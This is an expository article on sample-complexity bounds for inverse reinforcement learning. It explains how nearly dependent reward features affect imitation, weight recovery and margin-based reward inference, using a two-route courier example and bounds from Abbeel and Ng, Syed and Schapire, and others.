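# Sample-complexity bounds for inverse reinforcement learning and their dependence on feature conditioning

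## Inverse reinforcement learning, linear rewards and nearly dependent features

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from an agent's behaviour, assuming that the agent acts optimally or nearly optimally for that reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward and an algorithm looks for behaviour that maximises it. IRL is useful where people can perform a task but cannot write down what makes one performance better than another. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) lists helicopter flight, route prediction for taxis and the prediction of pedestrians' movements among its applications. Economists study a similar problem, revealed preference, in which they infer a buyer's preferences from the buyer's choices.

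Demonstrations take an expert's time, so it matters how many a learner needs. Sample-complexity bounds address this question, and many of them concern rewards that are weighted sums of known features. If two features rise and fall together almost everywhere in the data, the data provide little evidence about how the expert would trade one against the other. Some bounds become much weaker in that case, while others contain no quantity that depends on it. Much of this difference comes from each theorem's definition of success.

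### The decision problem and its vocabulary

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of S states, A actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, and a reward for each action in each state. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses highway driving as its example. There, a state might record the car's lane and speed and the positions of nearby cars, and a lane change would be an action. Rewards accumulate over either a fixed horizon of T steps or an infinite horizon. With an infinite horizon, a reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount γ is below 1.

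A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. For example, a driving policy might pull out nine times in ten when the left lane is free. The expert is the agent whose behaviour the learner observes, here a competent driver. A demonstration, or trajectory, is a record of the states the expert visited and the action it took in each, such as a single drive from slip road to exit. The learner usually knows or can estimate every part of the MDP except the reward.

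A linear reward has the form r(s,a) = θ·φ(s,a), where φ(s,a) is a vector of d known features and θ is a vector of d unknown weights. For driving, Abbeel and Ng suggest features such as whether the car has just hit another car and whether it is in the middle lane. The weights then determine how much each feature counts relative to the others. Abbeel and Ng say that they can drive competently but could not confidently specify these weights.

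The feature expectation of a policy π is the expected sum of the features along its trajectories, discounted if the problem has a discount:

μ(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ,aₜ) ].

For a feature that equals 1 in the middle lane and 0 elsewhere, the feature expectation is the expected discounted time in the middle lane. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a fixed horizon and take the undiscounted sum over T steps. Either way, the learner estimates the expert's feature expectation by averaging over the N trajectories it has. Because the reward is linear, the value of a policy, meaning its expected total reward, is θ·μ(π). Two policies with equal feature expectations therefore have equal value under every choice of weights, which is why a learner can match the expert's value by matching its feature expectation.

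### What behaviour leaves open

Even if the learner knew the expert's policy exactly in every state, many rewards would still fit it. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000), which formally introduced the IRL problem, characterised the set of all rewards for which a given policy is optimal. This set, called the feasible reward set, always includes some useless rewards. For example, Amin and Singh point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) that a reward that is constant everywhere makes every policy optimal.

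Setting such degenerate cases aside, some changes to a reward leave optimal behaviour alone. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number is one. Adding the same constant to every reward is another, as long as the agent cannot collect more or less of the constant by prolonging or shortening the task. The third change is less obvious. Pick any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and replace the reward for moving from s to s′ by

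r(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

This is potential shaping. Along a trajectory the added terms cancel in pairs, leaving only −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Every policy's return from a given start therefore changes by the same amount, and the ranking of policies stays the same. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain the intuition in economic terms, saying that more reward in this period and less in the next makes no difference in the long run. Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell had already proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that shaping and positive linear transformations preserve the optimal policy, and that any other transformation may change it unless further assumptions are made about the MDP.

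How much stays open depends on the model of the expert. An entropy-regularised expert picks better actions more often but not always, with a temperature β that sets the randomness. Such an expert reveals more than a perfect one, because the frequencies of the inferior actions show how inferior they are. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, proved that with a known temperature the policy fixes the scale of the reward, while potential shaping remains as an ambiguity. (If β is unknown, doubling both the reward and β changes nothing, and the scale is lost again.)

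Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give the remaining freedom an exact size. For an entropy-regularised expert with policy π, and for any function v on the states whatever, exactly one reward makes π optimal and v its value function:

r(s,a) = β log π(a|s) − γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) v(s′) + v(s),

where P(s′|s,a) is the probability of moving to s′. The count of unknowns agrees. A reward on states and actions has SA entries. A policy supplies S(A−1) independent numbers, since the probabilities in each state sum to one. That leaves S numbers free: with 100 states and 4 actions, 400 unknowns face 300 equations.

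Linear rewards shrink the problem and often remove the ambiguity. The learner seeks d weights instead of SA separate rewards, and a shaping term creates ambiguity only if some weighted combination of the features can reproduce it. Rolland and colleagues give a condition under which two experts, acting in different environments for the same linear reward, identify that reward, up to a constant if the features can express one. They assume that the features are linearly independent, meaning that no non-trivial weighted combination is zero in every state and action, and their condition concerns the rank of a matrix. Because rank is a whole number, it distinguishes dependent features from independent ones but does not measure how close independent features are to being dependent. Rolland and colleagues warn of a similar problem when the learner has to estimate the transition probabilities. Small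 perturbations can change a matrix's rank, so a test on estimated matrices may mislead.

All these results assume unlimited data, and Skalse and colleagues explicitly leave finite data sets to future work. Nearly dependent features are a finite-data problem, because infinitely many demonstrations would determine the weights but a realistic number may be far too few.

### A courier with two routes

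A small example makes this concrete. A courier repeatedly chooses between route A and route B, and cares about two features, time saved and fuel saved. Route A has features x/2 and route B has features −x/2, each measured from the midpoint between the routes. Two kinds of choice occur:

- With probability (1+ρ)/2, x = (1,1). Route A is better on both features, and the features agree.
- With probability (1−ρ)/2, x = (1,−1). Route A saves time and route B saves fuel, and the features conflict.

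Each choice is a complete decision problem with horizon T = 1, so there is no next state and the discount has no effect. The state is the kind of choice. The two features have mean zero and correlation ρ over both routes and all choices together.

The reward of A minus the reward of B is θ·x, which equals θ₁ + θ₂ when the features agree and θ₁ − θ₂ when they conflict. The courier's behaviour can depend on the weights only through this value. Choices where the features agree therefore provide evidence only about θ₁ + θ₂, however many the learner collects, and it needs choices where they conflict to learn about θ₁ − θ₂.

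At ρ = 0.99 a conflicting choice has probability 0.005. A learner with N = 1000 recorded choices can expect about 5 that bear on the difference and 995 that bear on the sum, and about 7 in 1000 such data sets would contain no conflicting choices. At ρ = 1 conflicts never happen, and time and fuel merge into one feature. By the identifiability theorems, the weights are identifiable in the exact sense for every ρ below 1, at least from an entropy-regularised courier with known temperature, but estimating them gets continuously harder as ρ approaches 1.

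Near dependence is also a property of the data more than of the features. For the purposes of the bounds, features are nearly dependent when some non-trivial weighted combination of them is almost zero wherever the data lie. The independence condition of Rolland and colleagues counts each state once, however rarely the expert visits it. Under that condition, the courier's features are as independent as possible, since the vectors (1,1) and (1,−1) are at right angles. They are nearly dependent in the data because one kind of choice is rare.

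### Smallest eigenvalue and condition number

The quantity that measures this comes from a matrix. For the courier, average the products of the entries of x over all choices. The result is the second-moment matrix of the feature difference between the routes:

M = [ 1  ρ ; ρ  1 ],

with ones on the diagonal and ρ off it. An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix only stretches or shrinks, and the eigenvalue is the factor by which it does so. Multiplying out shows that M sends (1,1) to (1+ρ) times itself and (1,−1) to (1−ρ) times itself. The eigenvalues are therefore 1+ρ and 1−ρ, and for positive ρ the smaller one, λ_min(M) = 1−ρ, belongs to the direction in which the weights trade off against each other.

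To see why this number measures information, let u be an error in the weights. It shifts the reward difference between the routes by u·x, and the average square of that shift is

uᵀMu = (1+ρ)/2 · (u₁+u₂)² + (1−ρ)/2 · (u₁−u₂)².

The two coefficients are how often each kind of choice occurs. An error along (1,−1) leaves only the second term. When ρ is near 1, the weights can be far off in that direction while barely changing the rewards the courier compares. If the courier chooses partly at random, the Hessian (curvature matrix) of the IRL loss has the same two eigenvectors.

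The condition number of M is the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue, (1+ρ)/(1−ρ). It compares the best-determined direction with the worst.

| ρ | λ_min(M) | Condition number of M | Expected conflicts in 1000 choices | Chance of no conflict in 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 500 | negligible |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 19 | 50 | negligible |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 199 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 1999 | 0.5 | 61% |

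If the learner records both features in units twice as large, every entry of φ halves and λ_min falls to a quarter of its value, but the condition number does not change. The smallest eigenvalue also depends on which matrix is used. The covariance matrix of the features, pooled over both routes, is M/4, so its smallest eigenvalue is (1−ρ)/4. A smallest eigenvalue of 0.01 therefore cannot be interpreted without knowing which matrix it belongs to and what units the features are in.

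With two features, the correlation ρ is enough to detect near-dependence. With more, pairwise correlations can miss it, as statisticians know from regression. If a third feature is the sum of two uncorrelated ones with equal variance, no pair has a correlation above 0.71, yet the three are exactly linearly dependent. *Regression with Highly Correlated Predictors* recommends a stricter check, the variance inflation factor 1/(1−R²), where R² is the share of one variable's variation that all the others together explain. For two features with correlation 0.99, the factor is about 50. The smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix also takes all features into account at once, and it appears directly in some of the IRL bounds.

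### Three goals

Whether any of this matters depends on how the reward will be used. A theorem about IRL might serve any of three goals found in the literature.

Imitating the expert means finding a policy whose value, under the expert's true reward, is close to the expert's own. Abbeel and Ng acknowledge that their algorithm may never recover that reward. Its guarantee depends only on approximately matching the expert's feature expectations. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, likewise hold that the inferred preferences need not be the true ones for imitation.

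Recovering the weights means estimating θ correctly, up to any remaining ambiguity. Skalse and Abate consider it crucial that the learned reward faithfully reflect the agent's intentions when the goal is to understand the agent's motivations.

Using the reward somewhere new means computing behaviour from it in an environment where the expert gave no demonstrations. Cao and colleagues trace this aim to the economist Robert Lucas, who argued that people's decision rules change when the policy regime changes, so patterns from the old regime are a poor basis for forecasting behaviour under the new one. Rolland and colleagues give the example of a Tobin tax, a levy on financial transactions. Assessing its effect requires knowing investors' preferences for trading. For this goal, the learner may estimate just one reward or the whole feasible reward set.

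The courier example shows that a learner can copy behavior almost perfectly while being wrong about what the courier cares about. Let the true weights be (0.8, 0.2), so that time matters most, and suppose the courier always takes the better route, which here is always A. A learner that gets the weights backwards infers (0.2, 0.8), so it takes A when the features agree and B when they conflict. At ρ = 0.99, the courier's feature expectation is (0.5, 0.495) and the learner's is (0.495, 0.5), which gives values of 0.499 and 0.496 under the true weights. If both move to a district where half the choices conflict, so that ρ = 0, the courier's value is 0.4 and the learner's is 0.1.

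Papers differ over how to measure success even when they share a goal. Arora and Doshi consider comparing rewards, policies and values. They object to comparing rewards directly, since different rewards can have the same optimal policy, and to counting the states where two policies differ, since a single wrong action may ruin the task. They prefer the gap between the value of the expert's policy and that of the learned one, which measures how well the learner copies the expert. The learner described above would score very well on this measure in the old district. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead require the recovered reward to generate a policy that satisfies Bellman's optimality condition (no change of action in any state improves it) under the true transition probabilities. Their sample complexity is of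 order S² log(SA), which is not directly comparable with a bound on value or on weights because the criteria differ.

### How to read a bound

A sample-complexity bound has the form: with at least N samples, the error is at most ε with probability at least 1−δ. The ε is the error the user will tolerate, and δ is the chance that the data turn out so unrepresentative that the guarantee fails. (Usage varies. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call δ the confidence, although a smaller δ makes for a surer result.) Abbeel and Ng's theorem is a convenient specimen. For features between 0 and 1 and weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1, their algorithm comes within ε of the expert's value if

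N ≥ 2d / (ε(1−γ))² · log(2d/δ).

Abbeel and Ng also ran their algorithm on a simulated grid with d = 64 features and γ = 0.99. No policy's return there can exceed 1/(1−γ) = 100. With ε = 10, a tenth of that maximum, and δ = 0.05, the formula requires about 100,000 trajectories. Halving ε quadruples that number, but cutting δ tenfold adds only 29 per cent, because bounds of this type depend on δ only through a logarithm.

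The formula is an upper bound on the number of samples needed, so fewer may be enough in practice. A lower bound gives a number of samples below which no algorithm can succeed on every problem in the class. If the two bounds match up to constant or logarithmic factors, the dependence on the remaining quantities is inherent to the problem class and not the result of a loose proof. An upper bound that divides by λ_min does not by itself show that nearly dependent features require more samples.

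O(1/N) notation omits constant factors, which may include λ_min of some matrix if the author treats it as fixed. Some bounds, including Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's, apply only above a minimum number of samples, called a burn-in. The burn-in can depend on conditioning even when the final rate shows no such dependence. It also matters whether ε stands for an error or its square, because a squared error that falls as 1/N is the same result as an error that falls as 1/√N.

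Finally, N counts different things in different papers. For Abbeel and Ng, and for Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, a sample is a whole trajectory, so 1000 samples with a horizon of 100 contain 100,000 decisions. In other work, a sample is a single transition, or a person's judgment of which of two trajectories is better. For the courier these counts coincide, since each trajectory is one decision and each decision is one comparison of two routes. Metelli and colleagues make the stronger assumption that the learner has a generative model. The learner chooses a state and an action, and receives a random next state together with an action drawn from the expert's policy in the chosen state. With such access to the courier, a learner could make all 1000 queries in the state where time and fuel conflict, instead of waiting for that conflict to turn up.

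## Matching the expert's feature averages: bounds without an eigenvalue

Abbeel and Ng's formula for the number of trajectories uses the number of features, the discount factor, the error ε and the failure probability δ. It doesn't depend on how the features relate to one another, so it gives the same number for two unrelated features as for two almost identical ones. This is because Abbeel and Ng aim only to imitate the expert, and use weights only to find a policy that matches the expert's feature expectations.

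### The algorithm

The learner knows the transition probabilities and has a solver that returns an optimal policy for any reward it proposes. Once it has estimated the expert's feature expectation from the N demonstrations, it works in rounds:

1. Take any policy and compute its feature expectation.
2. Find weights w, of Euclidean length at most 1, under which the expert's estimated value exceeds that of every policy found so far by the largest possible margin.
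3. If that margin is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise compute an optimal policy for the reward w·φ, add it to the collection and go back to step 2.

At the end, the learner can mix the policies in its collection by drawing one at random at the start of each trajectory and following it throughout. A mixture's feature expectation is the weighted average of its members' feature expectations, and some mixture comes within ε of the estimate. Abbeel and Ng prove that the number of rounds is at most of order d/(ε(1−γ))² · log(d/(ε(1−γ))). Additional rounds increase computing time but don't require more demonstrations.

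In the courier example, the algorithm copies the courier's policy exactly but recovers the wrong weights. As before, ρ = 0.99, the true weights are (0.8, 0.2) and the courier's feature expectation is (0.5, 0.495). Suppose the learner knows this feature expectation exactly and starts from the policy "always B", whose feature expectation is (−0.5, −0.495). The weights that best separate the two feature expectations are proportional to (1, 0.99). Under these weights, route A is better in both kinds of choice, though in conflicts only by 1 − 0.99, so the next policy is the courier's own and the algorithm stops. Rescaled to sum to 1, its weights are (0.503, 0.497), but the courier values time four times as much as fuel.

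### Deriving the number of demonstrations

The features lie between 0 and 1, so a discounted feature sum lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ). Multiplying by 1−γ turns it into a number between 0 and 1, and for each feature the learner averages N independent numbers of this kind. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of bounded random quantities, the average misses its true mean by more than τ with probability at most 2·exp(−2τ²N). The probability that at least one of the d averages misses is at most the sum of the separate probabilities (the union bound), which is

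2d · exp(−2τ²N).

Abbeel and Ng set τ = ε(1−γ)/(2√d). Requiring the expression to be at most δ and solving for N gives

N ≥ 2d / (ε(1−γ))² · log(2d/δ).

The √d is there because they measure distance by Euclidean length. If each of d coordinates is off by at most ε/(2√d), the whole vector is off by at most ε/2. Running the rounds until the margin falls to ε/2 uses up the other half of the error. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then turns a distance between feature expectations into a difference in value:

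|θ·μ(π) − θ·μ(π_E)| ≤ ‖θ‖₂ · ‖μ(π) − μ(π_E)‖₂ ≤ ε,

where π_E is the expert's policy and ‖·‖₂ is Euclidean length. This holds for all weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1, since their Euclidean length is then at most 1 too. The learner does not need to know which of them are the true weights, and the expert does not even have to be optimal.

With γ = 0.9, no return can exceed 10, so an error of ε = 0.1 is 1 per cent of the maximum. For δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 175,000 trajectories with d = 2 and about 2.7 million with d = 20. These are worst-case figures, and in Abbeel and Ng's driving simulation, one two-minute demonstration per style was enough for their algorithm to reproduce five driving styles. However, they judged the results by eye because the experiment had no true reward to measure a loss against.

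### Why near-dependence does no harm

For the courier, γ = 0 and d = 2. Adding ½ to every feature brings the features into the required range and changes all policies' values by the same amount. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula then gives 1753 choices whether ρ is 0, 0.99 or 1, even though no amount of data could determine the weights at ρ = 1.

To see why this is possible, return to the learner that gets every conflicting choice wrong and every other choice right. Its loss per choice is the probability of a conflict times the cost of the wrong route:

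(1−ρ)/2 · |θ₁ − θ₂|.

With weights of total size 1, this is at most 0.5 at ρ = 0 and at most 0.005 at ρ = 0.99. When the two features rarely differ, the learner gets little evidence about θ₁ − θ₂, but it also loses little reward by not knowing it. If the goal is to recover the weights, only the lack of evidence matters, so the bound must get worse. For imitation, near-dependence between the features makes the problem easier, if anything.

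Abbeel and Ng's driving experiment contains a dependence of this sort. Five of its features record which lane the car is in, counting the verges on either side as lanes, and exactly one of the five equals 1 at a time. Adding the same number to all five weights therefore changes every policy's return by the same amount. The algorithm still found usable policies, even though we can't determine that number from demonstrations.

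The limit on the size of the weights matters more than it seems to. Suppose that conflicts are rare but serious, so that getting them all wrong costs 0.5 per choice on average even at ρ = 0.99. Then |θ₁ − θ₂| has to be 100. If the weights can be W times larger, the learner must match the feature expectation W times more accurately, which multiplies N by W². Here that means a factor of 10,000, or 17.5 million choices. For general ρ the factor is 1/(1−ρ)², which is 1/λ_min(M)² for the second-moment matrix M of the courier's feature differences. So the formula is free of eigenvalues only as long as the weights stay small while the features grow alike. (It is also very loose in this case. About 600 choices give a 95 per cent chance of seeing a conflict, and one conflict is enough to copy a courier who always takes the better route.)

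### Twenty copies of one feature

Abbeel and Ng's bound has a different weakness, because it grows with the number of features even when the extra ones are redundant. With a single feature and the same ε, γ and δ as before, it gives about 74,000 trajectories. Listing that feature twenty times raises the bound to 2.7 million, 36 times as many, although the demonstrations are no less informative. The possible rewards are also the same, since twenty weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1 have the same effect on a repeated feature as one weight between −1 and 1.

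The proof is wasteful in two places. The union bound adds up twenty failure probabilities, even though the twenty averages are the same number and so fail together. The factor √d then allows for the possibility that the twenty errors might add up, but weights of total size 1 can only average them. Near-copies behave in almost the same way, because if two features differ by at most η in every state, their discounted sums differ by at most η/(1−γ).

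In Abbeel and Ng's grid experiment, however, the features were distinct. Each of the 64 features marked one region, and only about a tenth of the regions carried a reward. The algorithm learned from fewer trajectories when it was told which regions carried rewards, but not the values of those rewards. The number of trajectories needed may therefore depend somewhat on the number of features, but counting columns is a poor way to measure that dependence.

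### A better pairing of norms

Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007), reduced the dependence on d to a logarithm. They treat the problem as a zero-sum game in which the learner chooses a policy and an adversary chooses the feature weights that make the learner do as badly as possible relative to the expert. In each round, the learner computes an optimal policy for the current weights, and the adversary then shifts weight from the features on which that policy does well relative to the expert to the others. After the last round, the learner mixes all the policies equally.

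Their theorem requires

N ≥ 2 / (ε′(1−γ))² · log(2d/δ), with ε′ at most ε/3,

if the solver is exact, the reward is exactly linear and the trajectories are long enough for truncation not to matter. The factor d in front of the logarithm has gone, but the game is not the reason. Weights of total size 1 cannot turn a set of errors into anything larger than the largest of them:

|θ·v| ≤ (|θ₁| + … + |θ_d|) · max |vᵢ|.

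Estimating each coordinate to within a fixed fraction of ε is therefore enough, whereas Abbeel and Ng required ε/(2√d). Since N scales with the inverse square of the accuracy, dropping √d from the accuracy removes a factor of d from N. After an exchange with Abbeel, Syed and Schapire believe that this part of their analysis also applies to Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. Using the inequality in Abbeel and Ng's proof gives N ≥ 2/(ε(1−γ))² · log(2d/δ), provided the learner minimizes its largest error in any coordinate relative to the estimate.

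| Trajectories for ε = 0.1, γ = 0.9, δ = 0.05 | d = 1 | d = 2 | d = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbeel and Ng | 74,000 | 175,000 | 2,670,000 |
| Syed and Schapire | 664,000 | 789,000 | 1,200,000 |
| Abbeel and Ng's proof with the sharper inequality | 74,000 | 88,000 | 134,000 |

Syed and Schapire's figures are the highest when there are few features because their constant is nine times larger than the one in the bottom row. A factor of 4 comes from allowing features between −1 and 1, and the rest comes from dividing the error into thirds, where Abbeel and Ng divide it into halves. Twenty copies of one feature now raise the bound by a factor of 1.8 instead of 36. The remaining increase comes from the union bound.

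The number of rounds in the game-based algorithm grows only as log d, compared with d log d for Abbeel and Ng's. The learner may also do better than the expert if each feature is labeled in advance as good or bad. In one of Syed and Schapire's driving tests, the expert drove slowly, with 2.23 collisions a second and frequent trips off the road. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm copied this behavior, while the game-based algorithm drove at medium speed without any collisions. Without these labels, the learner has to include each feature together with its negative, and the game-based algorithm also only imitates the expert.

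### Variance in place of dimension

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, whose main theorem concerns errors in the weights, also bound the loss in value under any reward in the linear class. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the total features in one expert trajectory. Its trace, tr(Σ), is the sum of the variances of the d totals. Let B_θ be the greatest Euclidean length of the weights, and B_φ that of the feature total. With probability at least 1−δ, the loss is at most

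βΔ_H + 2B_θ · ( √(2 tr(Σ) log(2/δ) / N) + 4B_φ log(2/δ) / N ).

Here β is the temperature the learner uses, and Δ_H is the largest difference in entropy (randomness of action) between any two policies. The term βΔ_H accounts for the error added by making the learner's policy random, and it is zero when β = 0. The proof uses the fact that the expert's policy is one of the candidates. The learner picks the policy that best matches the estimated feature expectation, so apart from the entropy term, the learner's policy matches that estimate at least as well as the expert's does. The estimation error appears twice in the bound, once from the gap between the expert's policy and the estimate, and once from replacing the estimated feature expectation with the true one.

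The trace of a matrix is the sum of its eigenvalues, so a very small eigenvalue contributes almost nothing. For the courier who always takes route A, the time feature never varies and the fuel feature has variance (1−ρ²)/4. With β = 0, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound improves as the features become more alike, from about 1120 required choices at ρ = 0 to about 270 at ρ = 0.99 and about 210 at ρ = 1.

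Copies of a feature are harmless here too, if the user reduces B_θ to match. Twenty copies multiply the trace by 20, but spreading one weight evenly over them divides its Euclidean length by √20, so B_θ can shrink by that factor and the two effects cancel in the bound. Leaving B_θ at 1 worsens the bound because the class then includes rewards √20 times as large.

In general, the number of demonstrations must grow as 1/ε². Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, prove that any method can need on the order of σ²/ε² demonstrations when the expert is stochastic, where σ² is the variance of the expert's total reward. Their algorithm, which can also interact with the environment, needs this number times the logarithm of the size of the reward class. They also report upper and lower bounds by Moulin and colleagues for MDPs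 with linear structure. These bounds match at 1/((1−γ)ε)² demonstrations up to a constant factor and don't depend on the feature dimension d. The upper bound on interaction grows as d³, so a large feature set may increase only the amount of interaction needed.

### Imitation without a reward

Behavioural cloning learns a policy without estimating a reward. From a class Π of candidate policies, it picks the one that gives the expert's recorded actions the highest probability. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that if Π is finite and contains the expert's policy, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the squared Hellinger distance (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) between the learner's trajectories and the expert's is of order log(|Π|/δ)/N, where N is the number of demonstrations. This bound has no explicit dependence on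 the horizon T. Researchers had long thought that the number of demonstrations needed grew with T², because one wrong action takes the learner to states the expert never visited, and errors then compound.

When the total reward per trajectory is at most 1, the resulting loss in value falls as 1/N for a deterministic expert and as 1/√N for a stochastic one. The horizon T can still matter through the size of the policy class Π, which grows with T if it has a separate policy for every time step. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) therefore requires parameters to be shared across time steps for the result to hold.

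These bounds depend on the number of policies. The courier faces two kinds of choice, each between two routes, so there are four deterministic policies at every ρ, however many copies of the features the learner records. Cloning also has the faster rate if the courier never errs. The trace in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's bound includes variation in which choices come up, so their bound still falls only as 1/√N when the courier's behaviour is perfectly predictable. The number of features matters again if the policies are log-linear, meaning that the logarithm of an action's probability is a weighted sum of d features up to a normalising term. The squared distance is then of order d/N.

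Later work has found limits to this result. When the expert's actions contain noise at a known rate η, the bound in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) for recovering the clean policy includes the factor (1−η)^(−T−2), which is about 190 for η = 0.05 and T = 100. In tasks where the learner sees only part of the state, experiments in *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) found that errors grew strongly with the horizon, apparently because Π contained no good match for the expert and not because there was too little data.

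Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour cite a result by Simchowitz and colleagues that, with continuous actions, cloning methods that ignore the dynamics suffer worst-case errors exponential in the horizon. If the true reward is in the linear class, matching feature expectations avoids this, because the learner knows the dynamics and can check where its policy leads. When the learner must instead estimate the dynamics from the same demonstrations, Syed and Schapire's extension requires a number of trajectories that grows as S³A.

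### Only where the expert worked

All these guarantees apply only to the environment of the demonstrations. A feature expectation depends on the transitions and starting states as well as on the policy, so two policies with the same feature expectations in one environment may have different ones in another. Abbeel and Ng justify learning a reward by calling it the most "transferable definition of the task", but their theorem doesn't cover transfer. This limitation matters if someone wants to use the reward elsewhere, but not for a courier's assistant who will work the same district with the same mix of choices.

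A stricter kind of matching offers partial protection. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, still presents feature matching as the way around the ambiguity of rewards, and requires the learner's feature expectation to be close to the expert's from every starting state. For the courier, a starting state is a kind of choice, so a learner that met this condition could move to a district with any ρ. But it would have to match the courier on conflicts separately. By Abbeel and Ng's formula, it would need 1753 conflicts, and at ρ = 0.99 it would have to watch about 350,000 choices to see that many. The number of choices grows as 1/(1−ρ), the reciprocal of λ_min(M).

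## Finding a reward that keeps the expert optimal: a bound set by a margin

Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies to the learned policy, and the reward weights their algorithm uses to find it can be wrong. Komanduru and Honorio instead look for a reward that makes the expert's policy optimal under the true transition probabilities. Many rewards usually meet this requirement, so it is weaker than recovering the weights. In one respect it is stricter than imitation, because a reward fails if it favours the wrong action in a single unimportant state.

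The learner in their theorem knows the expert's action in every state but not the dynamics, so its samples are observed transitions, not demonstrations. Rewards depend only on the state, so they are linear in S features, each equal to 1 in one state and 0 in the others, and the reward vector R is also the weight vector.

### Optimality as a set of inequalities

Number the actions so that the expert always takes action 1. Let P₁ be the matrix of transition probabilities under that action, and let P_a(i) be the row of next-state probabilities after action a in state i. The values of the states under the expert's policy satisfy V = R + γP₁V, so V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R. Now suppose the agent departs from the policy once, taking action a in state i, and then returns to it. Its expected return falls by γ·F·R, where

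F = F(a,i) = (P₁(i) − P_a(i)) (I − γP₁)⁻¹.

A policy is optimal exactly when no single departure of this kind improves it. The expert is therefore optimal for R if and only if F(a,i)·R ≥ 0 for every state i and every other action a. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* gives this condition, which consists of S(A−1) inequalities. The entry of F(a,i) for state j is how many more discounted visits to j the agent makes, from the next step onwards, if it takes the expert's action in state i instead of a. Apart from its sign and a factor of γ, this entry is the feature advantage of action a for the feature "being in state j".

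The entries of every F vector sum to zero because the agent makes the same total number of discounted visits whichever action it takes. A constant reward therefore gives F·R = 0 for every F and passes the test trivially.

Geometrically, a reward defines a hyperplane through the origin, and the inequalities require all the F vectors to lie on one side of it. Komanduru and Honorio distinguish three regimes by the position of the origin relative to the convex hull of the F vectors (the set of all their weighted averages):

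1. The origin is inside the hull. Every hyperplane through it has F vectors on both sides, so no reward explains the expert's policy.
2. The origin is on the boundary. Some reward makes the policy optimal, but always in a tie with another action in some state.
3. The origin is outside. Infinitely many rewards make the policy strictly better than every departure from it.

*How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) gives a small example that covers both extremes. An expert faces one of two states for a single step and takes action 1 in both. If the only feature marks action 1 in both states, any positive weight explains the behaviour. If the feature marks action 1 in one state and action 2 in the other, the feature differences are +1 and −1. The origin lies between them, so only the zero reward fits. Changing the expert's action in one state instead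 of the feature would have the same effect.

The description of the first regime needs a small correction, because constant rewards always fit. The F vectors all lie in the subspace of vectors whose entries sum to zero, so their hull has no interior in the full S-dimensional space. Ramdas and Peña (2014), in *Towards A Deeper Geometric, Analytic and Algorithmic Understanding of Margins*, resolve this difficulty for general systems of inequalities by considering only the subspace that the vectors span. In the first regime, "inside" therefore means inside relative to that subspace, and "no reward" means no reward except a constant one.

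### Why half the margin is enough

With estimated transition probabilities, the learner has estimates F̂ of the F vectors. It then solves the linear program that Komanduru and Honorio propose:

minimise |R₁| + … + |R_S| subject to F̂(a,i)·R ≥ 1 for all i and all a ≠ 1.

They describe it as a support vector machine (a method that separates points by the widest possible gap) with only one class of points. The 1 on the right-hand side rules out the zero reward and the constant rewards. Ng and Russell's earlier linear program only requires F̂·R ≥ 0, while maximising the expert's total lead over the second-best actions. Its solution can satisfy some of the inequalities with equality, and then a slight error in F̂ is enough to violate them.

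The margin b is the largest number for which some reward R*, whose entries have absolute values summing to 1, satisfies F(a,i)·R* ≥ b for every i and a. Komanduru and Honorio call a positive margin strict separability. The margin is positive exactly when the origin is outside the hull.

Suppose every entry of every F̂ is within ε of its true value, with ε ≤ b/2. Then the program's solution R̂ passes the test. The proof has three steps.

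1. An error of at most ε per entry changes the product with R* by at most ε, since the absolute values of R* sum to 1. Hence F̂·R* ≥ b − ε, and the rescaled reward R*/(b − ε) satisfies all the program's constraints.
2. The program returns the smallest reward that satisfies them. The absolute values of R̂ therefore sum to at most 1/(b − ε).
3. Replacing F̂ by F costs at most ε times that sum, so F·R̂ ≥ 1 − ε/(b − ε). This is at least zero precisely when ε ≤ b/2.

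If ε is exactly b/2, the expert's action might tie with another. If ε is at most b/3, the same calculation gives F·R̂ ≥ 1/2, so the expert is strictly optimal and optimising R̂ under the true dynamics reproduces the expert's policy.

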